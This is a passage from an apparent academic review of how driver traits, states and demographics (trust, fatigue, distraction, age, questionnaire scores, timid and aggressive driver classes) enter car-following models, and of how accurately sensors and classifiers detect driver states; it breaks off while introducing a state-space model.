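**Trust in automation** can be a lasting disposition or a momentary judgement. Some people are generally inclined to trust machines, but trust in a particular vehicle may drop within seconds if the vehicle drifts towards the edge of the road. Researchers often measure both with questionnaires, but only the general inclination could reasonably stay fixed throughout a simulated trip. Liang and colleagues classify trust in both ways. They give it as an example of a driver trait when they discuss how much spare time a driver needs during a takeover, but list it with workload and comfort as a cognitive construct in their guidelines for measuring how well a takeover went.

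**Fatigue** changes as quickly as other driver states, but it is hard to separate from related conditions. Liang and colleagues define drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep, and fatigue as a broader mental or physical exhaustion, so a driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. They also distinguish arousal, the nervous system's general level of activation, which fatigue often lowers. Fatigue may come from long, monotonous monitoring or from high workload, so a cognitive construct such as workload can contribute to a driver state.

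**Distraction** could count towards either task demand or driver capability in Fuller's model. Van Lint and Calvert treat a distraction as an additional task, which increases demand. Liang lists the non-driving task as a driver state, on the capability side. Suppose a driver has a capacity of 1, of which driving takes 0.5 and a phone call takes 0.3. Adding the call to demand gives a saturation (demand divided by capacity) of 0.8. Subtracting it from capacity instead gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

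Both methods give the same answer on whether the driver is overloaded, because demand plus the call exceeds capacity exactly when demand exceeds capacity minus the call. They give different values for how close the driver is to the limit. A modeller who combined the two would count the call twice and get 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so the simulated driver would be overloaded even though neither method alone gives that result.

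Takeovers complicate this further. While the automation is driving, the driver has little driving for a video to distract from. The video affects the takeover mainly because of what the driver still has to do when the request comes, such as looking up and working out what is happening on the road.

**Driving style** is a trait, but researchers often infer it from behaviour, which driver states also influence. A short headway on one trip could reflect the driver's style or a temporary state. If the driver keeps a similar headway on several days in similar traffic, a lasting style is the better explanation.

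### The same words with different meanings

Authors use these terms differently. Van Lint and Calvert use "driver traits" for all relevant mental states, attitudes, preferences and skills, which covers most of what Liang divides among traits, states and constructs. Van Lint and Calvert use "personal traits" for preferences such as desired speed and headway, which drivers in their framework may change when a task becomes too demanding. These traits can therefore change within seconds, whereas Liang defines personal traits as lasting.

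"Driver state" has at least three meanings. Liang uses it for temporary conditions such as fatigue. In van Lint and Calvert's general equation, it means the driver's current reaction time and response parameters. Chrysikopoulos (2019), in *Development of a Driver Behavior Framework for Manual and Automated Control*, proposes describing driver state by workload and situation awareness, which are cognitive constructs in the four-class scheme.

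Closely related studies of takeovers also use these terms differently. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) groups age, use of driver-assistance systems, takeover style and trust as "driver characteristics". Its summary attributes drivers' sense of having had enough time mainly to "stable driver traits", which appears to mean all of these characteristics. A reader who knew only the four-class scheme would assume this finding excluded age.

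Lethaus and Kaul (2021), in *Cognitive factor forming an individual constituent in a driver model*, combine distraction, anticipation, stress and strain in a single "cognitive factor". For each of four channels of information (visual, auditory, tactile and verbal), they multiply the four components:

$$CF_n = D_n \times An_n \times St_n \times Sn_n$$

Distraction $D$, stress $St$ and strain $Sn$ range from 1, which means no effect, to 2. Anticipation $An$ lies between 0 and 1, where lower values mean faster reactions. The total factor is the product of the results for the four channels. Multiplying it by a driver's reaction time gives the reaction time in context. Lethaus and Kaul suggest using this calculation to estimate how quickly a driver will react when an automated vehicle hands back control.

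This factor includes elements from more than one of the four classes. In Liang's scheme, distraction by a non-driving task would be a driver state and anticipation a personal trait. Lethaus and Kaul define stress as all the external influences that affect a person mentally, so much of it would count as demand. They define strain as the immediate effect of that stress on the individual.

Lethaus and Kaul require the components to be sufficiently separate and independent, but their definitions make this difficult. If strain is the effect of stress, the two cannot be independent. Lethaus and Kaul also list fatigue and distress as internal sources of distraction, but a tired or distressed driver could equally have a high value for strain.

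### What the conflicts cost a modeller

Overlapping definitions can greatly exaggerate an effect, especially in a model that multiplies factors together. Suppose that tiredness slows a driver by 20% in each of Lethaus and Kaul's four channels. If the modeller enters this as distraction, reaction time is multiplied by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. If the modeller also enters it as strain, the multiplier becomes 1.2⁸, or about 4.30. At 20 m/s, a driver whose normal reaction time is 1 s would travel about 41 m before reacting in the first case and 86 m in the second.

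The permitted ranges allow much larger errors. With distraction, stress and strain all at 2 and anticipation at 1, each channel contributes a factor of 8, and the total is 8⁴ = 4,096, but Lethaus and Kaul's scale for interpreting the total stops at 9. They present the factor as a concept and leave future experiments to establish realistic values.

Calibration may not reveal the double counting. If one modeller sets distraction to 1.2 and strain to 1, and another does the reverse, their models produce identical reaction times. A modeller can infer only the product, 1.2, from recorded reaction times, and so needs a separate measurement of at least one component. Frameworks that do not multiply these components can have a similar problem. Van Lint and Calvert found that theirs could explain the same congestion pattern in several plausible ways.

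Misclassifying a factor can also make a simulated driver change too slowly or too quickly. If a modeller treats trust as a trait and fixes it at the start of a trip, the driver will trust the automation as much after it fails as before. If the modeller treats driving style as a state, a habitually cautious driver might become aggressive halfway through a trip for no reason.

Inconsistent terms also make it harder to reuse other researchers' results. Someone looking for evidence on "driver state" could find measurements of drowsiness, fitted reaction times and ratings of workload, and no single parameter could represent all three. Studies that use the same term for the same concept may still measure it with different questions, which Liang and colleagues call construct drift. They recommend standard, validated questionnaires to make results easier to compare.

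A modeller can avoid much of the confusion by writing down how to measure each factor, how quickly it may change and where it enters the equations. Trust would then need two variables: a general inclination to trust automation, which stays fixed during a trip, and current trust in the vehicle, which changes with how well the vehicle drives.

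## Demographics and personal traits

Demographic factors and personal traits both persist from one trip to the next. Age, gender and years of driving are easy to record, while traits are harder to measure but more closely related to behaviour.

### What age, gender and experience stand for

Age matters because other factors change with it. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (De Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) suggests that older drivers often miss signs and signals unintentionally because their vision and ability to divide attention have declined. Older drivers also usually have more practice and may be less inclined to take risks.

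Older drivers can be slower to react but also keep a longer headway, according to studies reviewed in *The Development of a Holistic Approach to Modeling Driver Behavior* (James, 2019). In a simulator experiment by Warshawsky-Livne and Shinar, drivers with a mean age of 62 took 20% longer to react than drivers with a mean age of 23. On real roads, Wu, Brackstone and McDonald found that drivers over 59 kept an average headway of 1.83 s, 23% longer than that of drivers aged 23 to 37, which implies about 1.49 s for the younger group. If a younger driver reacts in 1 s and an older one in 1.2 s, the older driver's extra 0.34 s of headway more than offsets the 0.2 s delay.

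Age therefore predicts longer headways but does not explain them. Older drivers may be compensating for slow reactions, or they may be in less of a hurry. A warning system that shortened reaction times might lead drivers who were compensating to follow more closely, but it would give unhurried drivers no reason to do so.

Gender has the same weakness. De Winter and colleagues cite a 1977 analysis by Storie, in which 25% of men at fault in an accident were driving too fast for the conditions, compared with 12% of women. Women featured nearly twice as often as men among errors of skill. De Winter and colleagues attribute such differences partly to biology and partly to practice and exposure, meaning how much a person drives. If women made more skill errors in the 1970s mainly because they drove less, the difference would shrink as they drove more, and a model with a fixed effect for gender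 would go out of date. Boyce and Geller, whose study James summarises, observed 61 people in an instrumented car. They found men and women equally prone to speeding, although men more often followed too closely.

Driving experience is a proxy for practice, but it also brings confidence. Accident risk falls steeply in the first few years of driving, yet de Winter and colleagues report that drivers with a few years' experience admit to somewhat more violations than drivers who have just passed their test.

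Demographic patterns can also come from very few people. Lochrane and colleagues, again in James's review, analysed more than 5,000 time-gap measurements from only 12 drivers. Among less experienced drivers outside roadworks, those with an advanced degree kept an average gap of 1.52 s, compared with 2.12 s for the rest. One or two drivers with advanced degrees who habitually followed closely could have produced the difference.

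Mehmood and Easa (2010), in *Development of a New and Improved Driver-sensitive Car-following Model*, include age and gender in a model by making reaction time depend on them. Acceleration is the difference between desired and current speed, divided by reaction time. A driver who is 1 m/s too slow would accelerate at 1 m/s² with a reaction time of 1 s, and at 0.83 m/s² with one of 1.2 s. In ordinary life, slower reactions also delay the driver's response, but this equation captures only the gentler acceleration.

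Mehmood and Easa calibrated and tested the model on 80 vehicles filmed from a tall building beside a Los Angeles freeway, and the simulated speeds closely matched the real ones. However, the variables they list for those vehicles do not include the driver's age or gender, so the match is not evidence that adding age and gender improved the model. The underlying evidence on age is also inconsistent. According to James, Mehmood and Easa's earlier simulator experiment found that reaction times shortened with age, whereas Warshawsky-Livne and Shinar found the opposite.

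### What drivers answer in trait questionnaires

The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), which the psychologist James Reason and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, is probably the most widely used questionnaire in research on driver behaviour. Drivers rate how often they do undesirable things. One version lists 34 of these, each rated on a six-point scale from "never" to "nearly all the time". Two groups of answers almost always emerge: deliberate violations, like speeding, and unintended errors, like misjudging a gap. De Winter and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between driving style and driving skill.

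The Driver Skill Inventory covers skill more directly. Drivers rate their own strengths and weaknesses in handling the car and driving safely, but they may not know how good they are. The DBQ has a similar problem, since error scores stay roughly constant over the first years of driving even though accident risk drops sharply. De Winter and colleagues suggest that drivers forget their errors, or compare themselves with others who have equally little experience.

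In the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, drivers indicate how well statements about driving habits and feelings describe them. Kleisen used it to compare the driving styles of young drivers and found, according to James, that women scored higher on the patient and careful styles and men on the risky, angry and high-velocity styles.

Sensation-seeking scales measure people's appetite for new and intense experiences and their willingness to take risks for them. The questions cover tastes and activities in general, so the scores reflect more than self-reported speeding. Schwebel and colleagues, cited by de Winter and colleagues, studied 101 older drivers and found that sensation seeking correlated with DBQ violations (r = 0.29) but not with errors (r = −0.07). This supports the idea that violations reflect motives more than ability.

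Evidence linking sensation seeking to recorded driving is thinner. Brackstone compared sensation seeking with following distance in an instrumented vehicle and, according to James's summary, found a relationship only at speeds up to about 30 mph. The study had only 11 participants, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

### How well the scores predict crashes and speed

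The evidence is best for the DBQ, because de Winter and colleagues pooled the results of many studies. The table shows average correlations, with the number of samples in brackets.

| What researchers compared with the score | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that drivers reported themselves | 0.13 (67) | 0.09 (56) |
| Accidents in official or company records | 0.04 (7) | −0.03 (4) |
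| Recorded speed, on roads or in simulators | 0.24 (20) | −0.08 (16) |

A correlation of 0.13 means that violation scores account for under 2% of the variation in reported accidents. De Winter and colleagues argue that no questionnaire could do very well here, because accidents are rare and partly a matter of luck. They simulated five million drivers who differed in their underlying tendency to have accidents, then correlated that tendency with the accidents each driver had. The highest possible correlation was

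$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+1}}$$

where $m$ is the average number of accidents per driver. With 0.5 accidents each, typical of three years of self-reports, even a perfect measure of the tendency would reach only 0.58. With 0.16, typical of three years of official records, it would reach 0.37.

Violations correlate more strongly with reported accidents when there is more data on each driver. De Winter and colleagues analysed responses from 975 new drivers who had answered four surveys over three years. Combining the surveys raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.24.

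Other researchers think even the small correlations are inflated. Candid drivers may admit to both violations and accidents, while drivers who want to look good may hide both, so the two answers would correlate whatever happened on the road. Af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline (2011), in *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, tested the DBQ on four samples of private and professional drivers and found that it predicted only self-reported accidents. Af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, reanalysed the literature, including unpublished results, and estimated the true correlation between violations and accidents at below 0.07. They also found weaker correlations after controlling for exposure, which suggests that people who drive more have more chances both to break rules and to crash.

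The rarity of accidents explains part of the gap between self-reports and records, but probably not all of it. Dividing the self-report correlation of 0.13 by its ceiling of 0.58 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.22 with the underlying tendency. Multiplying that by the ceiling for official records, 0.37, gives about 0.08, twice the 0.04 in the table. The comparison is rough because the recorded accidents come from few samples and cover different periods, but it is consistent with the bias that af Wåhlberg and colleagues describe.

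Speed is a better test for traffic modelling. Instruments measure it, so a driver's way of answering questionnaires cannot affect both measures, and a simulated driver needs a desired speed anyway. But a correlation of 0.24 is weak. In Schakel and colleagues' simulation, the desired speeds of car drivers had a standard deviation of 12 km/h. If the correlation also held for desired speed, a driver one standard deviation above average on violations would be expected to want 0.24 × 12 ≈ 2.9 km/h more than average. Among drivers with that score, desired speeds would still have a standard deviation of about 11.6 km/h, barely less than the 12 km/h for all car drivers.

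### Drawing drivers from a distribution

Modellers can include lasting differences without knowing where they come from. Van Lint and Calvert write the usual exogenous method as

$$\theta_i \sim g(\mu, \sigma)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of driver $i$, drawn from a distribution $g$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Drawing each parameter separately can produce simulated drivers with combinations of traits that few real drivers have. James describes a simulator experiment with 15 people in which Itkonen and colleagues found a trade-off between following closely with strong reactions and hanging back while driving smoothly. If a modeller drew headway and acceleration independently, many simulated drivers would follow closely but react gently, a combination that may be both rare and dangerous. Drawing the parameters jointly avoids this, but requires recordings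 that show how they vary together.

*Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) compares two ways of modelling variation between drivers: multiplying a driver's response by an individual factor and adding an individual term to it. The choice affects whether small disturbances in traffic die out or grow into stop-and-go waves.

### Timid and aggressive drivers

A simpler option is to divide drivers into a few classes. The best-known example builds on Gordon Newell's car-following model, in which a driver in congestion repeats the leader's movements after a delay $\tau$ and a distance $d$ further back:

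$$x_i(t+\tau) = x_{i-1}(t) - d$$

Here $x_i$ is the driver's position and $x_{i-1}$ the leader's. At a steady speed $v$, the spacing between the fronts of the two vehicles is $d + v\tau$. With $d$ = 7 m and $\tau$ = 1.26 s, traffic waves travel backwards at 20 km/h, and the spacing at 10 m/s is 19.6 m.

In Newell's model, if the leader slows to 10 m/s, every follower eventually does the same and the disturbance never grows. Laval and Leclercq studied recorded vehicle movements in 2010 and saw drivers depart from this pattern. They therefore let each driver's spacing differ from normal by a factor $\eta$. A timid driver might open the gap to 1.2 times normal, or 23.5 m in the example. To gain the extra 3.9 m over 4 s, that driver must travel about 1 m/s slower than the leader. The next driver then follows a car doing 9 m/s, and another timid driver further back slows the traffic behind even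 more. Their simulations with timid and aggressive drivers reproduced oscillations that appear spontaneously and develop into stop-and-go waves.

The labels describe spacing rather than temperament. In *Microscopic Traffic Hysteresis in Traffic Oscillations*, Chen, Laval and colleagues (2012) called drivers aggressive if $\eta$ was below 0.9 before a slowdown and timid if it was above 1.1. They measured 235 leader-follower pairs on the Los Angeles freeway and found that originally aggressive drivers tended to drop back during a slowdown, as the timid driver does in the example above, while originally timid drivers tended to close up.

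Part of this may be a statistical effect. The cameras covered about 640 m of road, which a car crosses in roughly a minute at 10 m/s. Some drivers will have been unusually close by chance when they were classified, and would have drifted back towards their normal spacing anyway. Chen and colleagues treat the category as a trait of the driver, but a single crossing cannot establish that the same person would be aggressive on another day.

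Whether driver classes are worth including in a model depends on what the model is meant to predict. In *A behavioral car-following model that captures traffic oscillations* (2012), Chen, Laval and colleagues found a strong correlation between a driver's behaviour before and during an oscillation. This correlation matters for predicting individual vehicles, but a model with fewer parameters was good enough for predicting overall traffic.

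Traffic models can produce stop-and-go waves without a mix of timid and aggressive drivers, so the waves alone don't prove that such drivers cause them. The original IDM simulations reproduced congestion patterns with identical vehicles. *Noise-induced instability of uniform flow in single-file traffic systems* describes a model in which random fluctuations in drivers' responses are enough to cause the waves, which disappear when the fluctuations stop.

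Experiments give this rival explanation some support. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations*, compared convoys in China with cars on a circular track in the United States. In a Chinese convoy led at 25 km/h, the standard deviation of speed was 0.31 m/s for the first following car, 1.11 m/s for the tenth and 1.46 m/s for the nineteenth. Variation grew quickly over the first ten cars and more slowly after that. In many traditional models, it at first grows slowly and then faster, and some researchers have concluded that the waves come from accumulated random influences.

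Results for driver classes are also hard to compare across models. Peng, He and Lu, in *A new car-following model*, found that aggressive behaviour improved traffic flow and timid behaviour made it less stable. In Laval and Leclercq's account, both behaviours contribute to stop-and-go waves. These results do not necessarily conflict, because "aggressive" refers to a term in each model's own equations.

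### Different models for different drivers

Ossen and Hoogendoorn found from helicopter recordings that drivers may differ in which car-following rule describes them, as well as in the rule's parameters. One driver's movements might best match a rule based on the gap to the vehicle ahead, while another's might fit better with a rule that includes vehicles further ahead.

Hoogendoorn, Ossen and Schreuder, in *Properties of a microscopic heterogeneous multi-anticipative traffic flow model*, also needed several types of model, and found large differences in parameters even among drivers who fitted the same type. But they note that the recordings may have caught drivers in different driving regimes, which could also explain the differences. Wang and colleagues, whom James cites, lend this explanation some support. For more than 65% of their drivers, different models best described acceleration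 and braking. The best-fitting model may therefore depend as much on the situation as on the driver.

The case for using several models is weaker when they all fit about equally well. Brockfeld, Kühne and Wagner, also in James's review, fitted ten models to cars on a Japanese test track, and the average errors ranged from 15.1% to 16.2%. The differences between drivers were larger than those between models. With margins this small, measurement errors could determine which model fits a given driver best, and it would be reasonable to start by varying the parameters of one model.

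### Why a fitted headway is not a trait

A driver's fitted headway depends on the rest of the equation as well as on how they drive, so a short one does not by itself show that the driver is bold. Suppose someone follows steadily at 20 m/s, well below their desired speed, with a gap of 32 m. In the IDM+, that gap equals the standstill distance plus speed times desired headway. The same driving therefore gives a desired headway of 1.2 s with van Lint and Calvert's standstill distance of 8 m, 1.45 s with Schakel and colleagues' 3 m, and 1.5 s with Treiber and Kesting's 2 m.

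Headway also depends on the situation. Ossen and Hoogendoorn found indications that car drivers want a shorter headway behind trucks, so a driver recorded behind a truck could look bolder than they are.

To link the parameter to a trait, researchers need a separate measure of the trait and repeated recordings of each driver in similar traffic. As with accidents, a single recording is an unreliable measure of a driver's usual behaviour. Suppose drivers' usual headways have a standard deviation of 0.3 s, and each driver's headway varies from trip to trip with the same standard deviation. If a questionnaire correlates at 0.4 with the usual headway, its expected correlation with the headway from one trip is only 0.28. Averaging four trips raises that to 0.36.

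James fitted the IDM, Gipps's model and a version of Wiedemann's to 665 freeway trips from a large American study of everyday driving that also recorded driver demographics. Parameters differed between demographic groups, and James could use personal attributes alone to assign drivers to groups with similar driving behaviour. However, the groups were specific to each car-following model, which is a problem if they are meant to represent types of driver.

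Kummetha (2020), in *Incorporating Biobehavioral Architecture into Car-Following Models*, gave questionnaires to 90 people who then drove in a simulator. Kummetha sorted them into two groups by behaviour and performance and developed an extended Intelligent Driver Model for each group. These models predicted car-following efficiently in validation tests. Because the grouping used driving performance as well as questionnaire answers, the tests do not isolate what the answers contribute. A stricter test would be to predict people's headways on later trips from their questionnaire scores alone and check whether those predictions beat ones based on age and annual mileage.

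## Driver states such as fatigue, distraction and stress

A habitually cautious driver can become drowsy on a long trip, look at a phone or get angry with another road user. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) describes a driver's condition along five dimensions: drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotion and being under the influence of a substance such as alcohol. The four-class scheme classes mental workload as a cognitive construct and the other four dimensions as driver states.

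### Drowsiness, fatigue and arousal

Fatigue, or exhaustion, can occur without drowsiness, the state between being awake and being asleep. Someone who gets up at 3 a.m. to drive to an airport, by contrast, may be drowsy but not fatigued. A break without sleep can relieve fatigue, but a drowsy driver needs at least a nap. When the two occur together, it is hard to tell how much each impairs driving.

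According to Liang and colleagues, fatigue can turn into drowsiness if it keeps arousal, the nervous system's level of activation, low for long enough. High arousal can counteract sleepiness, so a near miss may make a drowsy driver alert for a while, but the driver still needs sleep. Too much arousal also impairs driving, for example when a stressed driver overreacts.

Confusion between the terms makes crash statistics hard to compare. *Survey and synthesis* reports 785 fatal crashes due to drowsiness in the United States in 2018, when 36,835 people died on the roads. Hartley estimates that fatigue plays a part in about 35% of fatal crashes in rural areas and 12% in urban areas. Fatigue is the broader term, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Investigators have no equivalent of a breath test for tiredness, so the figures also depend on how they decide that a driver was tired.

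### Sleep loss, overload and monotony

May and Baldwin, in *Driver fatigue* (2009), argue that the right countermeasure for driver fatigue depends on its cause. Sleep-related fatigue comes from sleep debt, being awake too long or driving at a low point in the body's daily rhythm, and it resists most countermeasures. Task-related fatigue comes from the driving itself.

Desmond and Hancock divided task-related fatigue into two forms in *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001). Active fatigue comes from making continuous adjustments over a long period, as in dense traffic or poor visibility. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never requires a response, as on a monotonous motorway or in a partly automated car. Making driving easier should reduce active fatigue but could make passive fatigue worse.

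Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), induced both forms of fatigue in a driving simulator. In their first experiment, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group repeatedly corrected for gusts of wind, a second monitored a fully automated car, and a third drove normally. The windy drive produced the highest workload and the most distress, while the automated drive produced the lowest workload and the largest loss of energy, interest and concentration. Students on the windy drive ended up more engaged than those who drove normally, so the "active fatigue" drive may have been at least as stressful as it was tiring.

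In the second experiment, 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the three conditions. They then drove manually on a straight road without wind, and after about two and a half minutes a parked van pulled out in front of them. Only passive fatigue slowed their braking and steering. It also made a crash more likely but did not affect how steadily they kept to their lane. A driver can therefore seem in good control until an emergency occurs. However, the students in the passive group had only just taken back control, so some of the delay may have come from readjusting to manual driving.

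Saxby and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Matthews and Desmond, which found that fatigue impaired steering on straight roads but not on bends. This counts against treating fatigue as a fixed loss of capability, which should impair steering more on bends because they are harder to drive. Matthews and Desmond attributed the result to tired drivers underestimating how much effort the straight roads needed.

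Passive fatigue may take a while to affect drivers' responses. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, people's performance on a signal-detection task began to decline after 40 minutes of automated driving, and their brain recordings changed at around the same time.

### Distraction as a form of inattention

Inattention means paying too little attention to activities critical for safe driving, whatever the reason. Distraction is inattention caused by a competing activity. A drowsy driver who stares ahead without noticing brake lights is inattentive but not distracted.

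*Survey and synthesis* distinguishes four types of distraction. Manual distraction takes a hand off the wheel, visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, auditory distraction has the driver listening to another sound, and cognitive distraction occupies the driver's thoughts. One activity can involve several types. Texting is manual, visual and cognitive, whereas a hands-free call is mainly auditory and cognitive.

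Visually distracted drivers tend to slow down and wander more within their lane, because they have to correct errors that built up while they were looking away. Looking away can also be dangerous when following another car. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, and the leader brakes at 3 m/s² just as the driver behind looks away for 2 s. The gap shrinks by only 6 m in that time, but it is closing at 6 m/s when the driver looks back.

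Cognitive distraction narrows drivers' gaze, especially vertically. Drivers also respond less well to objects on the road, particularly those that are unexpected or hard to see, and may miss important things even while looking at the road.

*Car following and microscopic traffic simulation under distracted driving* (2021) uses a simulator experiment to study phone use. The researchers estimated the parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model and the older GM car-following model for each kind of distraction. Drivers responded less strongly to the vehicle ahead while talking on the phone, and especially while texting. In a traffic simulation with these parameters, texting lowered average speeds and made speeds more variable, and talking had a similar but weaker effect. The slower traffic is not necessarily safer, because the simulated drivers also responded less to the vehicle ahead.

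Kircher and Ahlström object to treating every glance away from the road as distraction, because drivers need to look elsewhere at a junction and have attention to spare on an easy road. They also warn of hindsight bias, since people often know what the driver should have been looking at only after a crash. In their theory of minimum required attention, drivers are attentive as long as they gather enough information for the current situation, even if they are also doing something else.

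Ahlström and colleagues turned this theory into an algorithm. Each place the driver needs to check, such as the road ahead or a mirror, has a buffer that fills while the driver looks there and drains while the driver looks elsewhere. The driver counts as inattentive when any buffer is empty. Suppose a full buffer for the road ahead lasts 2 s and fills as fast as it drains. A glance of 1.5 s at a phone leaves 0.5 s, and looking back at the road for 0.3 s raises this to 0.8 s. A second glance at the phone, this time for 1 s, then empties the buffer, which a rule that only flagged glances longer than 2 s would miss.

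### Stress, emotion, alcohol and drugs

People feel stressed when they think a situation demands more than they can handle. This resembles Fuller's account of overload, but stress depends on how drivers perceive the situation, so they can feel stressed on a road they could handle safely. *Driver State Modeling through Latent Variable State Space Framework in the Wild* (Tavakoli, Boker and Heydarian, 2022) cites studies that link stress and negative emotions to higher accident rates. These links do not establish cause, since difficult traffic could produce both stress and accidents.

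Dargahi Nobari (2025), in *Modeling human driver in takeover scenarios*, defines an emotion as having three components: a subjective experience, a bodily response, and an outward expression or behaviour. A camera can directly record only the last, so it may miss anger in a driver who keeps a straight face.

Alcohol intoxication is the easiest state to define, because a breath or blood test gives a precise alcohol level, but a car cannot keep running these tests during a trip. Alcohol slows reactions and makes lane keeping less steady. Other drugs vary too much to count as a single state, since sedatives lower arousal and stimulants raise it.

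### How researchers detect a state

Monitoring systems calculate indicators, such as blink rate, from sensor data and use them to estimate the driver's state. A standard indicator of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 70% or 80% of the pupils. If the eyelids cover that much for a total of 6 s in a minute, PERCLOS is 10%.

| Source of data | What researchers look for | Main difficulty |
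|---|---|---|
| Camera facing the driver | long, slow eye closures in drowsiness; gaze away from the road in visual distraction; concentrated gaze under cognitive load | poor light, glasses and head movements |
| Heart sensor | a slower, more variable heartbeat in drowsiness; a faster one under stress or workload | unrelated events, such as sudden braking, also change it |
| Skin conductance sensor | higher conductance as arousal or task difficulty rises | it needs contact with the skin and does not identify the cause |
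| Brain-signal sensor (EEG) | changes in electrical activity, the clearest bodily sign of drowsiness | drivers would have to wear electrodes |
| Steering and lane position | fewer small corrections and more large ones in drowsiness; more wandering in the lane | visual distraction has similar effects, and there is nothing to measure while the automation steers |

Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues compared several of these sources in a driving simulator. Blinks, eye closure and head position revealed drowsiness best, followed by heart rate and breathing, and then by steering, speed and lane position.

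Passive fatigue could be harder to detect. According to *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, it causes sleepiness without typical signs such as yawning. In Saxby and colleagues' experiment, lane position would not have revealed it either.

### Reported accuracy and what it means

*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies, of which only 12 directly involved Level 3 automation. The table gives some of the accuracies in the review.

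| Data | What the system classified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Video | drowsiness | 95.3% |
| Images | distracted driving, in two versions of one dataset | 99.7% and 96.7% |
| Infrared video | which area the driver was looking at | 73.1% to 83.1%, depending on time of day and glasses |
| Images of faces | emotion | 66% |
| Brain signals, facial muscles, pulse, breathing and skin conductance | drowsiness in a simulator | 98.6% |
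| Wrist sensor | fatigue, in two or three levels | 88.7% or 85.6% |
| Heart, skin conductance, video and traffic data | mental workload on a real expressway | 97.8% |
| Brain signals, skin conductance and heart | mental engagement in a simulator, tested on new people | 82% |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, people and labels differed. A label is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they train and test a system. It may come from drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness, the task the experimenter gave them, or someone's judgement of an image. "Distracted" could therefore mean that a driver was doing a second task or that the driver's performance had worsened. Wu and colleagues judged 22 of the 85 studies to be at high risk of bias because their labels were subjective or inconsistent.

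A system can also have high accuracy while failing to detect rare states. Suppose a driver is drowsy in 20 of 1,000 one-minute recordings. A system that always classified the driver as alert would be 98% accurate but would detect none of the drowsy minutes. A system that classified 95% of both the drowsy and the alert minutes correctly would detect 19 of the 20 drowsy minutes but also raise 49 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct.

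Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the system's sensitivity (the share of drowsy minutes it detects) and its false-alarm rate. In Wu and colleagues' review, 38 studies reported accuracy but only 24 reported sensitivity.

### Whether detection works for new drivers

People's faces and heartbeats differ, so a system may learn how particular people look or react when they are tired. The strictest common test trains the system on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each participant. Wu and colleagues identify only the 82% accuracy for mental engagement as coming from such a test.

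Detection of driver states can be much less accurate for people who were not in the training data. Tavakoli and colleagues cite one study in which accuracy fell from 91% to 74% for detecting stress from facial movements, and another in which it fell from 95% to 68% for detecting workload.

*Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2021) summarises more encouraging results from two road studies by Solovey and colleagues. A system that learned each driver's own patterns reached about 75% accuracy with 20 drivers, while one that had to work across people reached about 90% with 99 drivers. These figures suggest that a large and varied training set can help a system work for new drivers. They do not show that personal calibration is harmful, because the studies also differed in size.

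Meteier and colleagues' own results depend heavily on the design of the test. They recorded 90 people, mostly students, during 20 minutes of simulated automated driving. Half of the participants counted backwards aloud in twos from 3,645, and a classifier had to identify who was counting. It was 94% accurate with one 20-minute recording per person, 95% with 4-minute recordings, 90% with 2 minutes, 89% with 1 minute and 84% with 30 seconds.

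The 20-minute result comes from testing on people outside the training set, because each person supplied only one recording. It may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers had used all 90 people to narrow down the classifier's settings. They do not say whether they kept each person's shorter recordings together. If they did not, the same person could have appeared in both training and testing. Because each participant either counted throughout or did not count at all, a classifier could then have scored well by recognising individuals.

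It is also unclear whether the classifier detected workload or speech. Talking changes breathing, and breathing was one of the most useful signals. The people who counted rated their workload higher, but only at 4.64 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.90 for the others. A group that spoke aloud without doing arithmetic would have helped separate the two explanations.

### States that persist and overlap

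No single recording length suits both phone glances and drowsiness, because a glance may last a second or two, whereas drowsiness can build up over an hour. Longer recordings tend to give more reliable estimates, but those estimates are less current. An estimate from the last 4 minutes reflects the driver's average condition about 2 minutes ago, and a car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 km in that time. A 2 s glance also barely affects the average, because it takes up less than 1% of the recording.

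Massoz and colleagues addressed this by using one minute of video to estimate drowsiness over four lengths of time at once. The estimates over the shortest time responded fastest, and those over the longest times were the most accurate. Another approach is to forecast the driver's state. At 100 km/h, a drifting car can leave its lane in about 2 s, so even a forecast 10 to 20 s ahead would be useful.

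Driver states are also harder to detect when they overlap. Drowsiness slows the heart and stress speeds it up, so a driver with both might have a normal heart rate. Most research does not deal with such combinations. Of the 56 papers on driver monitoring that *Survey and synthesis* analyses, 44 cover drowsiness, but only 19 cover more than one state.

Latent-variable models estimate several states together. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from measurements. Tavakoli and colleagues used a state-space model, which follows such quantities over time with two equations:

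$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t + q_t$$

$$y_t = C x_t + D u_t + r_t$$

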